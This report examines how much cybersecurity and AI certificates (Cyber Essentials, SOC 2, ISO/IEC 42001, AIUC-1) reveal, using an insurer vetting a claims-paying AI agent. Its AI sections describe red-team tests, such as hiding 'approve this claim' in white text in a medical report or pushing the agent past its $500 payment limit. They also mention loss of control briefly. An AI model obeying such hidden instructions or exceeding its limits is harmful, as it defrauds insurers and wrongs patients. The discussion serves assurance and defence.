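Insurance claims reveal some breaches that would otherwise stay hidden, because a company that wants its losses paid has to tell its insurer. The most impressive figures are for Cyber Essentials, the British scheme covering five basic areas of security. *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), cites 2022 claims data showing that certified organizations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy.

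The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* reports that in October 2024, cybersecurity minister Feryal Clark cited a figure of 92% and said the government could now "prove" that Cyber Essentials drives better security. The comparison can't prove that, because organizations mostly choose whether to get certified. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* notes that just over 31,000 organizations held a certificate that February, fewer than 1% of those eligible. In DSIT's survey, current and former certificate holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for organizations that had never been certified. The holders also thought it highly likely they would have adopted the controls without the scheme.

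Still, selection would have to be very strong to explain a 92% gap alone. In the example of 2,000 firms, the gap would be only 67% even if all the careful firms and none of the careless ones were certified. Selection alone would produce a 92% gap only if uncertified organizations had 12.5 times the claim rate of certified ones for reasons unrelated to the scheme. The figure is therefore a good reason to think that the controls prevent some claims, but not that they prevent 92% of them.

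When there are few claims, one or two more can also change the result. If a certified group made 2 claims and an uncertified group of equal size made 25, the certified group would have 92% fewer, but two more claims in that group would reduce the gap to 84%. Some certified organizations also get insurance free with the certificate, and they may be more likely to forget they have it, and so not claim, than companies that bought a policy separately.

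The UK government doesn't always credit the certificate itself. Its *Cyber Essentials scheme* page attributes the 92% to organizations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place", so an uncertified company with the same controls might do just as well. The National Cyber Security Centre, which runs the scheme with DSIT, chose the controls to stop attacks from the internet that use publicly known tools, according to its *Cyber Essentials brochure*. It rejected additions partly because they would have made certification harder and more expensive.

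Other research tests the controls directly. DSIT cites a 2015 study by Such and colleagues in which the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) uses reports of real incidents. The researchers drew the steps of each attack as a tree and counted the steps that the controls could have blocked. Studies like these can show what working controls would stop, but not how many certified companies have them, especially as the basic certificate relies on a self-assessment that a certifier reviews.

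DSIT's evaluators asked people for their views instead of measuring the scheme's effect on successful attacks, because attacks may be infrequent and organizations may be reluctant to disclose them. Clark had said that organizations that require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. But in the evaluation, only 8% of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since using the scheme to manage supplier risk, and 57% said it was too difficult to tell.

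In the same survey, 42% of the 53 organizations that had ISO 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, and a certificate may cover one department while the survey answer covers the whole company. Even so, a buyer shouldn't assume that a company with an ISO 27001 certificate has all five controls in place.

### Better auditors and fewer breaches

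Nobody seems to have published a convincing comparison of breach rates between companies with and without a SOC 2 report or ISO 27001 certification. The stock-market studies described earlier measured investors' reactions. The best evidence of cause and effect comes from a related kind of audit. An accounting firm that audits a listed company's financial statements also tests the computer controls that affect the accounts, such as who can change payment records. If it finds a weakness, the company may look for the same weakness in other systems.

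Liu (2023), in *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches*, examined whether better financial statement audits reduce breaches at US listed companies. Liu used events that improved the auditor without any decision by the client. Companies choose their auditors, so comparing the clients of good and bad auditors would run into the selection problem.

One such event was an auditor's first inspection by the public board that oversees auditors of listed companies. The board first inspected different auditors in different years. Companies whose auditor had been inspected were 0.4 percentage points less likely to have a breach in a given year than companies whose auditor had not yet been inspected, a reduction of about 20%.

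Liu also studied what happened after one of an auditor's clients had a breach, which could teach the auditor what to look for. The auditor's clients in other states became 0.7 percentage points less likely to have a breach, a reduction of about 40%. The reduction took at least two years to appear.

Neither result is conclusive. The inspection result was significant only at the 10% level and came mainly from small audit firms, and breaches had begun to fall a year before the inspections. When Liu allowed for changing economic conditions in each state, auditors' learning had more than twice the estimated benefit, but the estimate was no longer statistically significant. Liu (2025), the version published in *Management Science*, uses inspections that found faults in auditors' testing of computer controls and again finds fewer breaches when that testing improves.

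Liu's work suggests that a good auditor can improve security even in systems the audit wasn't meant to examine, and that inspection by a public board helps make auditors good. That board doesn't inspect SOC 2 auditors, so their clients may not see the same gains.

### Complaints about checkbox compliance

Checkbox compliance means satisfying the wording of a requirement without reducing the risk it was meant to address. The phrase covers several separate complaints, some stronger than others.

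A common complaint is that security staff spend their time collecting evidence instead of reducing risk. *Compliance Is the Enemy of Security* (Trent, 2026) describes teams that spend weeks assembling screenshots for auditors while former administrators keep their access because removing it doesn't match a numbered control. Trent cites an estimate that security teams in regulated industries spend 30% to 70% of their time on compliance, but the range is wide and its origin is vague.

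Treating the certificate as a sales tool may make employees less careful. Danylak and colleagues asked 437 people to imagine working for a certified cloud provider where a coworker shares a password against the rules. Participants who saw a greater threat of losing customers were less willing to follow the rules. Perceiving a security threat increased fear of the consequences, which made people more willing to follow them. The experiment needs repeating because it measured only intentions and the finding about losing customers surprised the researchers.

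The best argument for audits is that they force basic practices on firms that had none. A 12-person startup may not have a list of who can open its database until an auditor asks for one. In DSIT's survey, 72% of organizations that had never held Cyber Essentials used no other security scheme or standard. Among certificate holders, 76% said they had taken precautions beyond the scheme's five controls, and some told interviewers that the certification process had exposed gaps they hadn't known about.

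This contradicts the holders' belief that they would have adopted the controls anyway, a belief DSIT suspects is partly overconfidence. Trent himself accepts that compliance is valuable as a minimum. The reply is strongest for young vendors, but at a company that already has good security, collecting evidence may well take time from more useful work.

Critics also say that vendors leave their problems out of the audit's scope. In *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, Zeltser writes that vendors have an incentive to exclude their weakest processes and to time the test period to avoid known bad months. Trent adds that attackers aren't limited to systems in scope. The claims vendor might exclude an old test server that still holds a password for the live claims database. An attacker who finds the server can log in to the database, even if the auditor found nothing wrong with the database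 itself.

A vendor can have a legitimate reason to limit the scope, since it can then have the product customers buy audited without paying to examine the whole company. The insurer can reject a scope that leaves out something it needs, and it can check that each test period begins when the last one ended, which makes it harder for the vendor to hide a bad quarter. But the insurer can't object to the omission of a forgotten server if it doesn't know the server exists.

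Another complaint is that audits are backward-looking. Trent's example is MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer product with both SOC 2 and ISO 27001 credentials. In 2023, attackers used a previously unknown flaw in it to steal data from many organizations. However, finding flaws in code isn't a SOC 2 auditor's job. Schoenfeld (2020) notes in *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?* that SOC audits don't guarantee against breaches any more than financial audits guarantee against fraud.

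Equifax is a better example of certification failing than MOVEit, because its employees left a known flaw unfixed, which a working management system should prevent. Past behavior is still useful evidence, since a vendor that closed accounts on time all last year will probably do so next month. The greater danger is that staff relax once the auditor leaves. A yearly audit gives them a reason to stay careful. Automated checks, like those in FedRAMP 20x, can catch a lapse sooner.

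Audit reports can improve security even if most buyers don't read them, which is the last complaint. If 5% of a vendor's 200 customers read the report closely, ten are looking for problems, and the vendor doesn't know which ten. If one of them gets the vendor to close accounts faster, all 200 benefit. The vendor's own managers also see the findings, so security can improve even if no customer opens the report.

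That defense depends on the auditor having done the tests. If the auditor did none, as former clients allege of Delve's auditors, the managers can't learn anything from the report, and careless buyers keep such reports profitable. Edelman made the same point about seals, arguing that a worthless one can survive as long as enough people trust it.

### Data that would settle the question

The clearest answer would come from a randomized trial. The British government could offer free Cyber Essentials certification to a random half of a large group of small companies and compare insurance claims in the two halves. The comparison would have to include companies that declined the offer, to avoid the selection problem.

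Suppose certification cuts the yearly claim rate from 4% to 3%. If every invited company accepted and none of the others got certified, the trial would need about 5,300 companies in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only half of the invited companies accepted, the gap between the halves would shrink to 0.5 percentage points, and each half would need about 22,700 companies. A trial that size would be large, but more than 31,000 organizations already hold the certificate.

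SOC 2 costs too much to give away on that scale, so researchers would need to rely on differences in timing. An insurer could compare each client's claims before and after its first report with those of similar clients that got their reports later. The insurer would need to record each company's size, industry, amount of sensitive data and report scope. A case in which one large customer suddenly required SOC 2 from all its suppliers would be even better, since careful and careless suppliers would have to get it at the same time.

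Researchers could also copy Liu's method, because the AICPA's tougher peer reviews will reach SOC 2 audit firms at different times until about 2029. If breaches fall first among the clients of firms that have had the new review, better auditing is probably part of the reason. Researchers can test auditors by experiment too. Schoenfeld (2024) cites work in India by Duflo and colleagues on whether environmental auditors reported truthfully and how polluting companies responded. For SOC 2, a second firm could repeat the tests behind a random sample of reports.

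Breaches are rare, so it would help to measure something more frequent, such as software updates. Murciano-Goroff (2019) tracked when 213,810 companies updated their web server software and found that those using older versions were more likely to be hacked. Researchers could use the same kind of data to see whether vendors update faster after their first audit. They could also test the complaint that controls lapse when the auditor leaves by checking whether updates slow down once the test period ends.

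Researchers would need to know who was certified and when for all of these studies except the trial. Schoenfeld had to collect SOC data by hand because the reports aren't public and most companies in the sample didn't list their audit status online. A public register of each vendor's auditor, scope, dates and type of opinion would provide much of this information without revealing the test results.

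In the meantime, the insurer can ask for the measures with the best evidence behind them. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2023) reviewed studies of security controls and found that no authority ranks them by how well they work. The most effective control was managing the attack surface, which includes limiting the systems that outsiders can reach, followed by installing software fixes quickly. The insurer can ask the vendor for a list of its systems reachable from the internet and the number of days it took to fix each critical flaw over the past year.

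## What ISO/IEC 42001 and other AI certificates check

So far, the insurer has asked how well the claims vendor protects data. Now suppose the vendor adds an AI agent, software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out steps toward a goal. The agent reads the medical reports attached to a claim, recommends a decision, and pays approved claims of up to $500 without waiting for a person. The insurer also needs to know whether the agent makes up diagnoses or could be tricked into paying a fraudster. The vendor sends an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence.

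### What the standard requires

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) is a standard for organizations that provide or use AI products. Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024) is an identical national edition, so a certificate for "AS ISO/IEC 42001" covers the same requirements.

Like ISO 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard with its requirements in clauses 4 to 10. An organization must adopt an AI policy, assess and treat its AI risks, check its own work and fix what goes wrong. It must also determine its role in relation to the AI systems it works with. The claims vendor rents its model from an AI developer and builds a product on it, so the vendor's certificate would cover how it builds and runs that product. It would not cover how the developer trained the model, which would fall under the developer's own certificate, if it has one.

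The main addition is the *AI system impact assessment*, in which the organization considers how a system could affect individuals, groups and society, including through foreseeable misuse. In an ordinary risk assessment, the vendor might worry that it would lose customers over wrong decisions, but here it has to consider the patient whose treatment the insurer refuses to pay for.

Annex A lists 38 reference controls in nine areas. As with ISO 27001, the organization records its choices in a Statement of Applicability.

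| Area | Controls | Example at the claims vendor |
|---|---|---|
| AI policies | 3 | Review the AI policy each year |
| Internal organization | 2 | Give staff a way to report concerns about the agent |
| Resources | 5 | List the data, tools and people the agent depends on |
| Impact assessment | 4 | Record how a wrong refusal could harm a patient |
| System life cycle | 9 | Test each new version and monitor it in use |
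| Data | 5 | Record where the test claims came from and check their quality |
| Information for others | 4 | Tell insurers about incidents and known limits |
| Use of AI | 3 | Keep the agent to the claims it was built for |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Agree with the model's developer on who handles which risks |

The life-cycle controls come closest to what the insurer wants to know because they call for testing, but the vendor sets the pass mark. Suppose one vendor allows its agent to wrongly refuse up to 2% of valid claims. In a test of 1,000 valid claims, the agent wrongly refuses 15, or 1.5%, and passes. A competitor allows 8%, and its agent passes after wrongly refusing 60 of 1,000, or 6%. If both vendors follow their own procedures, both can hold the same certificate, although the competitor's agent makes this mistake four times as often.

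### What the auditor examines

DQS's *ISO 42001 explained*, a guide from a certification body, describes the same two-stage audit and later surveillance as for ISO 27001. An auditor at the claims vendor might pick one change, such as the switch to a new model in September, and follow it through the records. The auditor would check whether someone updated the impact assessment, whether the agent met the vendor's test criteria, who approved the release, and whether anyone fixed any problems the test found.

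An auditor can learn a lot this way. A vendor that switched models without testing the new one would have trouble explaining why. But the auditor reads the vendor's test results and doesn't normally prompt the model. If the 1,000 test claims were all simple, the agent might do much worse on complicated cases, and the auditor would notice only by asking how the vendor chose the claims.

Auditing an AI management system takes some knowledge of AI, which is one reason for ISO/IEC 42006. Published in July 2025, this standard adds to the general rules for certification bodies by setting out what auditors must know and how much time an audit should take. Before then, certification bodies issued certificates under the general rules alone.

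As with ISO 27001, the buyer should confirm that the certifier is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 specifically. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* page, for example, lists accreditation for the standard from three national bodies, in the US, the Netherlands and Britain.

### Certificates at the AI developers

Several large AI companies got certified early. Amazon's cloud business announced a certificate in November 2024 for four services, including Amazon Bedrock, which gives customers access to models from several developers. Anthropic announced its accredited certification in January 2025. Google lists the standard among its cloud certifications.

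A buyer should check OpenAI's trust portal for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, because the company's SOC 2 report and FedRAMP certification don't imply that it has one. For any of these companies, the scope stated on the certificate matters as much as it does for ISO 27001.

Anthropic has released several generations of models since January 2025. A certified company doesn't need a new certificate for each one, because the certificate covers how the company manages AI. The buyer of a current model is therefore relying on an audit of that management process, which may have taken place before the model existed.

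### What the certificate leaves open

The insurer can write down its questions about the claims agent and mark the ones that the vendor's certificate answers.

| The insurer's question | Does the certificate answer it? | Where else to look |
|---|---|---|
| Does the vendor have a process for assessing AI risk? | Yes | |
| Has it considered how wrong decisions affect patients? | Yes, but not how well | The impact assessment |
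| Is someone responsible for the agent? | Yes | |
| How often does the agent invent facts? | No | Tests on sample claims |
| How often does it obey instructions hidden in a document? | No | Attack tests |
| How often does it exceed its task? | No | Attack tests and activity logs |
| Are those rates low enough for this insurer? | No | The insurer's own decision |

The differences between models on such questions can be large. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. Of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, the firm reports the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus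 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The models ran at different effort settings, so small gaps mean little.

If two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions, one that answers 59% of the other 300 wrongly instead of declining gives about 177 wrong answers, and one with a 4% rate gives 12. But a buyer also needs to know how many questions each model answers correctly, because a model with a lower rate can still give more wrong answers. A model that knows 900 answers and has a 59% rate gives 59 wrong answers. A model that knows only 400 and has an 11% rate gives 66 and declines to answer the other 534.

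An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not reveal any of this. Google built both Gemini models, yet one guesses almost three times as often as the other, so a buyer could not use a certificate for Google's management system to choose between them.

The test is a limited guide to claims work because it measures what a model remembers, while the claims agent works from the patient's file. A model that guesses freely at trivia might still copy a diagnosis correctly from a report. The insurer would learn more by running a few hundred of its own old claims through the agent, including some whose files lack the answer.

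### What AIUC-1 adds

AIUC-1 is a private standard meant to answer some of the remaining questions by testing the agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. According to KPMG, which holds an AIUC-1 certificate for one of its own AI capabilities, experts from Anthropic founded the company and developed the standard with the law firm Orrick, the Cloud Security Alliance and the research organization MITRE. Zeltser reports in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC presents the framework as a "SOC 2 for AI agents".

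AIUC reproduced the July 2026 edition in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The edition has 51 requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Many resemble ordinary security controls, such as limiting who can change the agent's settings. Others are specific to AI. For example, the vendor must define which changes need approval, including a new model, and test the agent internally before releasing them.

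Six of the requirements call for tests by outsiders, at least every three months.

| Subject of the test | What a tester might try on the claims agent |
|---|---|
| Resistance to attack | Hide "approve this claim" in white text in a medical report |
| Harmful outputs | Provoke an abusive or biased reply to a patient |
| Out-of-scope outputs | Ask it which medicine to take |
| Risks the customer defines | Submit the same invoice under two claim numbers |
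| Invented facts | Ask for a diagnosis that isn't in the file |
| Use of tools | Get it to pay $5,000 when its limit is $500 |

Fieldguide (2026), an audit-software company that has the certificate, says certification involves thousands of attack scenarios based on real incidents. This is much closer to what the insurer wants than a record that the vendor has a testing procedure.

Not every requirement applies to every agent, and some are optional. The optional ones include flagging high-risk outputs for human review, letting users stop or redirect the agent, and monitoring its outputs across the vendor's risk categories. Human approval for sensitive actions, such as large payments, is a supplementary control, so an insurer cannot assume that a certified agent must ask a person before it pays a large claim.

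The wording also matters for the most serious risks, where AIUC-1 asks vendors to "implement or document" safeguards against the use of their systems for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. A claims vendor could reasonably point to the safeguards of the company that built its model. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in this area and in safety, and he advises buyers to look at the specific testing behind them.

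### Reading the test results

None of the six testing requirements sets a maximum failure rate. They require the vendor to have the tests done, record the results and follow up on problems. AIUC may apply thresholds when it decides whether to issue a certificate, so the insurer should ask what they are and how close the agent came to them.

Suppose the tester hid instructions in 1,200 documents and the agent obeyed six of them, a rate of 0.5%. That sounds low, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has an independent 0.5% chance, the chance that at least one of 200 altered documents works is:

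*1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%*

The rate alone isn't enough to judge the danger, because a real attacker might do better than the tester by learning from each failure, or worse if the vendor notices and blocks the account after ten attempts. A fixed payment limit works even when the agent is fooled. If separate software stops the agent from paying more than $500 per claim or more than 40 claims a day, the most it can lose is $20,000 a day. AIUC-1 requires limits of this kind on agents' tool use, and the insurer can check the numbers.

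Testing every three months also leaves a gap. If the vendor replaces the model one week after a test, up to 12 weeks could pass before the next test. At 200 claims a day, the new model would handle 16,800 claims over those 12 weeks after being tested only by the vendor. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that changes to a model, its instructions, its tools or its permissions should prompt a new review of the affected controls. The insurer's contract could require a new outside test before the vendor switches models.

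### Who tests, who certifies and who insures

AIUC accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests and issues the certificates. The auditors assess the vendor's controls. The audit firm Schellman became the first accredited auditor in February 2026 (Schellman, 2026), and BSI also assesses vendors' controls.

Schellman's *What is AIUC-1* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards and work with the vendor to close them. AIUC then tests the agent, and finally an outside auditor does a full audit. Schellman stresses that it only assesses vendors and doesn't advise them. AIUC, however, helps prepare the vendor for a certificate that it will issue itself, which the rules for ISO certifiers don't allow.

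AIUC also sells insurance for AI agents, and its certificate helps vendors qualify for that insurance. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and some ratings were too generous. He also cites Zack Korman's argument that AIUC's combined roles create a conflict of interest at every step.

AIUC's founders answer that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if certified agents fail. That could be an advantage over SOC 2 auditors, who don't pay for their clients' breaches, but it depends on how much of the loss AIUC would bear. In a hypothetical case, AIUC earns $20,000 from a certificate and sells the vendor a policy that pays out $5 million if the agent fails badly. Passing a weak agent raises the yearly chance of that payout from 1% to 3%, which adds $100,000 to the expected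 loss, so AIUC would do better to refuse the certificate. But if other insurers carry 90% of the risk, AIUC's share of the added loss is $10,000, which is less than it earned from the certificate. And if the vendor never buys a policy, AIUC bears none of the loss.

The insurer could therefore ask whether the vendor has bought the insurance, who would pay out under it, and what it covers. A policy that covers fraudulent payments might not cover patients whose claims the agent wrongly refused.

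Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to certify and which tools and data flows to include. A certificate for an agent that only summarizes reports is no evidence about another that makes payments. He also says the certificate reflects the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results.

AIUC acknowledges some of these limits. It told the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in outside assurance, and warned that relying on a few testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". If every insurer accepts the same test and the test misses an attack, that attack may work on all the agents they insure at once.

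### The combination with SOC 2

In October 2026, the AICPA joined AIUC in offering what Bramwell calls an assurance certification. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026).

SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other. A SOC 2 auditor could check who can change the agent's payment limit, while an AIUC-1 tester tries to make the agent exceed it. Either check alone would miss something. For example, the tester might find that the limit works perfectly, but it is little use if 30 engineers can raise it without approval.

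"Comprehensive" may overstate the coverage, however, because the vendor can leave things out of either half. The insurer should confirm that both halves cover the same product and the same period. Suppose the SOC 2 test period ran from January to June, the vendor changed models in August, and the AIUC-1 tests ran in October. The tests would cover the new model, but no accountant would have checked how the vendor approved the change.

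The insurer should also find out exactly what the accountant's opinion covers. SOC 2 auditors answer to state boards and peer reviewers, but Zeltser observes that AIUC-1's authority comes from AIUC alone, with no outside accreditation body above it. The AICPA's involvement would better answer that criticism if someone independent of AIUC also checked its tests.

### The Cloud Security Alliance's AI scheme

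The Cloud Security Alliance has extended its public registry, STAR, to AI. The scheme uses the AI Controls Matrix, whose first version had 243 control objectives in 18 areas. At the first level, vendors publish their own answers to a questionnaire based on the matrix. At the second level, they also need an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

The list is more detailed than Annex A, and the Cloud Security Alliance publishes instructions for auditors to go with it. Its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* are for organizations that buy AI, so the insurer could use them to audit itself. One of the first steps is to confirm that the organization's purchasing policy states its audit requirements for vendors. This check is sensible, but like much of ISO/IEC 42001, it concerns procedures.

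As in the original registry, the first-level answers are public but unchecked. The insurer can use them to compare what several vendors say about hidden instructions.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme | What it examines | Who does the work | How often | What a buyer can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organization manages AI | A certification body | Every year, with a full audit every three years | A certificate, and the audit report if the vendor shares it |
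| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and its controls | An auditor for the controls, AIUC for the tests | Audit every year, tests at least every three months | A certificate, and test results on request |
| STAR for AI, first level | The vendor's answers about its AI controls | The vendor | When the vendor updates its answers | All the answers |
| SOC 2 | The controls behind a service | A CPA firm | Usually every year | The full report, under a confidentiality agreement |
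| Artificial Analysis's tests | A model | Artificial Analysis | As new models come out | The scores |

The insurer's agent consists of a model, instructions, tools and payment limits, and only AIUC-1 tests all of these together. A low guessing rate is a good sign, but the vendor could still connect the model to a payment system with no limit. AIUC itself argues that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish that a particular deployment is under control, and that a provider's certificates don't show that a customer has set up its own use of the product properly. Both points are right, though they favor the service AIUC sells.

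A vendor may hold several of these documents. Fieldguide, for example, has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 Type 2 report and AIUC-1 certification. The audit firm Sensiba says companies with ISO 42001 have already done some of the work for AIUC-1, because both cover governance and data security. This overlap saves the vendor money, but it also means the three documents aren't three independent pieces of evidence for a buyer.

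### The case for auditing the management system

Despite these gaps, one reason to certify an AI company's management is that auditors can do it now. There is no agreed limit on how often a claims agent may invent a diagnosis, and experts could argue about one for years. But an auditor can already check whether the vendor has set any limit, tested the agent against it, and acted when the agent failed.

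Good management rules, such as a requirement to test every new model before release, also still apply when the vendor changes models. A certificate based on one model's scores could be out of date almost as soon as it arrives if the vendor changes models every eight weeks, since the AIUC-1 process alone takes four to eight weeks. This advantage is probably the best argument for ISO/IEC 42001, because AI products change much faster than most things that certifiers examine.

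Cost also matters. A vendor with 12 AI features would need 288 outside tests a year to run all six tests on each feature every quarter. A management system can cover all 12, and the vendor can save outside testing for features that make payments or handle medical records. Schellman recommends a similar division, with ISO 42001 as the foundation for the whole organization and AIUC-1 for the organization's most autonomous agents. Schellman audits for AIUC-1 and also works on ISO certification, so it benefits if companies buy both, but the reasoning is still sound.

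Tests also miss things that management audits can catch. A tester might find that the agent refuses too many claims from patients with rare diseases. The tester is less likely to discover that nobody at the vendor has authority to switch the agent off on a Sunday, or that the support team has been deleting patients' complaints about it.

The defense is weaker when the vendor has set itself an easy target, as the competitor did by allowing 8% wrong refusals. Certified companies also don't always follow their own procedures, as the Equifax breach showed.

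The insurer can address much of this by asking for records that the certified management system should already have produced. These include the impact assessment for the claims agent, the pass marks the vendor chose, and the test results for the model now in use. A well-run vendor should find them within a few days. If it can't, the insurer has reason to doubt that the management system works as certified, and should test the agent before letting it pay claims.

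## Whether a certificate could make AI safety sell

The claims vendor will pay for outside tests of its agent if it expects them to win or keep customers. SOC 2 spread among cloud vendors because customers asked for it, and firms that sell AI assurance hope customer demand will do the same for AI safety certificates. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), which proposes certifying developers that use only data from a public trust, gives three conditions for such a certificate to work. Customers must be able to tell who holds it, some of them must care, and those who care must spend enough to cover the developer's compliance costs.

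### When a certificate can sell a hidden quality

The experience with cloud security suggests a more detailed list.

| Condition | Cloud security | AI mistakes that hurt the buyer | AI harm to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assessor can test for the quality | Partly, by sampling controls | Largely, using the buyer's own cases | Poorly, because the worst events are rare |
| The buyer bears the loss | Usually | Usually | Rarely |
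| Buyers can compare results | Roughly | For models, but seldom for finished products | Hardly at all |
| The assessor has access and independence | Good access, but the vendor pays | Good access, but the vendor pays | Limited access, and the developer usually pays |
| A large buyer or a law requires a certificate | Often | Sometimes | Seldom |

SOC 2 shows that a certificate can sell without meeting all five conditions. It sells because buyers bear the cost of a breach and large customers insist on a report, even though vendors can choose easy controls and lenient auditors. A certificate for AI safety could likewise become popular before anyone has good tests to base it on.

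### Who bears the loss

Suppose the claims agent pays out $50,000 a year on fraudulent claims, and outside testing would help the vendor cut that to $20,000. The insurer would gain by paying up to $30,000 a year more for the tested agent. It would also have reason to pay for protection against leaks of medical records, since it would have to deal with the patients and regulators afterward.

If the agent refuses a valid $2,000 claim, the patient loses $2,000 and the insurer keeps it, unless the patient appeals or a regulator steps in. The insurer may still care about its patients and reputation, but it has less financial reason to pay for a test that finds wrong refusals than for one that finds wrong payments.

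Customers have even less reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers, because the risk of it doesn't make the claims agent worse at handling claims. A criminal might use the model behind the agent to plan a cyberattack on a hospital. Researchers also worry about loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend and people can't correct or stop it.

In a hypothetical case, a safeguard would cost an AI developer $20 million a year and halve the yearly chance that its model contributes to a $100 billion disaster, from 0.1% to 0.05%. The expected saving is $50 million a year, well above the cost. If the developer split the cost evenly among 10,000 business customers, each would pay $2,000 a year. But a customer such as an insurer that would bear $1 million of the damage would gain only $500 a year, and it would get that $500 without paying as long as the other 9,999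 customers paid.

The company that builds an AI model may do too little to prevent even harm to customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that supplies several competing businesses. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost, and the developer gains from preventing the mistake only through the fees it can negotiate. Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximize their industry's profit, while the developer may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefit. For example, if $10 million of extra safety training would save the businesses $15 million, but the developer could collect only half of that in fees, the training would lose it $2.5 million.

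Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks. The developer's incentive would presumably be weaker for those risks, because the businesses that pay its fees would bear little of the loss.

Some safeguards protect both customers and strangers. Training a model to ignore instructions hidden in documents makes it harder for an attacker to defraud the claims agent or turn it against someone else. Protecting the model's weights, the files that contain the trained model, benefits customers less reliably. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a company may secure its public service well while leaving its weights exposed. Anyone who stole them could run the model without the company's safeguards. A customer who reads a clean SOC 2 report on the public service might never learn about the weakness, and might not lose anything because of it.

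### Whether buyers pay more for certified AI

Nobody seems to have published sales figures that compare AI vendors with and without a certificate, so the evidence comes from surveys and experiments. *Enterprise AI buyers increase spending but demand proof* (Salivio, 2026) reports a survey of 450 senior technology buyers in the UK, the US, France and Germany. Of these, 78% said that many AI companies make claims that are hard to verify or compare. 27% said purchases are delayed when claims are hard to verify, and 16% said deals are abandoned.

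A certificate is supposed to solve this problem, but only 36% of the buyers said independent validation helps build trust. More buyers cited each of four other kinds of proof, including clear explanations of how a product works (46%) and customer case studies with measured results (41%). When claims were hard to check, 37% said their organizations favored larger or more established suppliers, so a well-known brand may partly substitute for a certificate. The survey came from the Hoffman Agency, a public relations firm, which benefits if vendors decide they need to communicate better.

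The audit firm A-LIGN is more optimistic. Its *Why ISO 42001 Is About to Become Table Stakes* predicts that companies will need ISO/IEC 42001 just to compete within two years, because prospective customers are asking salespeople more questions about AI. A-LIGN would profit from that demand, and it admits that the market hasn't fully caught up. Customers' questions about AI also don't show that they will accept a management-system certificate as the answer.

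Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, tested certification directly by asking 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it an online adviser should invest. Each person got a human adviser, an AI adviser with no quality assurance, an AI adviser with a certificate from TÜV (a well-known German testing organization), or an AI adviser with a mathematical proof that it would follow their preferences.

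| Adviser | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|
| AI without quality assurance | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI with a TÜV certificate | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI with a mathematical proof | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The differences among the three AI advisers were not statistically significant, and neither the certificate nor the proof increased trust. However, the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. People's choices varied so much that the 95% confidence interval for the certificate's effect runs from a loss of about €4,800 to a gain of about €10,400, or 20%. The researchers also told participants that the certificate didn't ensure that the adviser worked correctly, and most advertising is less open about such limits.

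People in another experiment did pay for assurance. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, offered 610 people an AI shopping assistant that increased their earnings but might leak their data to a pricing algorithm, which would then offer them a worse deal. When participants knew the chance of a leak was 30%, about half used the assistant, the same share as in a group that faced an equivalent cost from a random lottery. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, they were less willing to use the assistant if the risk came from a leak than if it came from the lottery. They then bid for a label that would protect them from a leak in a second round, and on average offered more than it was worth in expected earnings.

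The two experiments are compatible. Erlei and colleagues' label was perfectly reliable and protected money that participants could lose, while Tausch and colleagues' certificate came with a disclaimer and protected imaginary money. Buyers may well pay for a certificate that reliably prevents a loss to them, but AI certificates are not yet that reliable. A label that merely sounds reassuring may have a different effect, as Dorsch and Deroy (2024) found in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*. Calling car AI "trustworthy" made it seem easier to use and more benevolent, without significantly changing people's judgments of specific situations.

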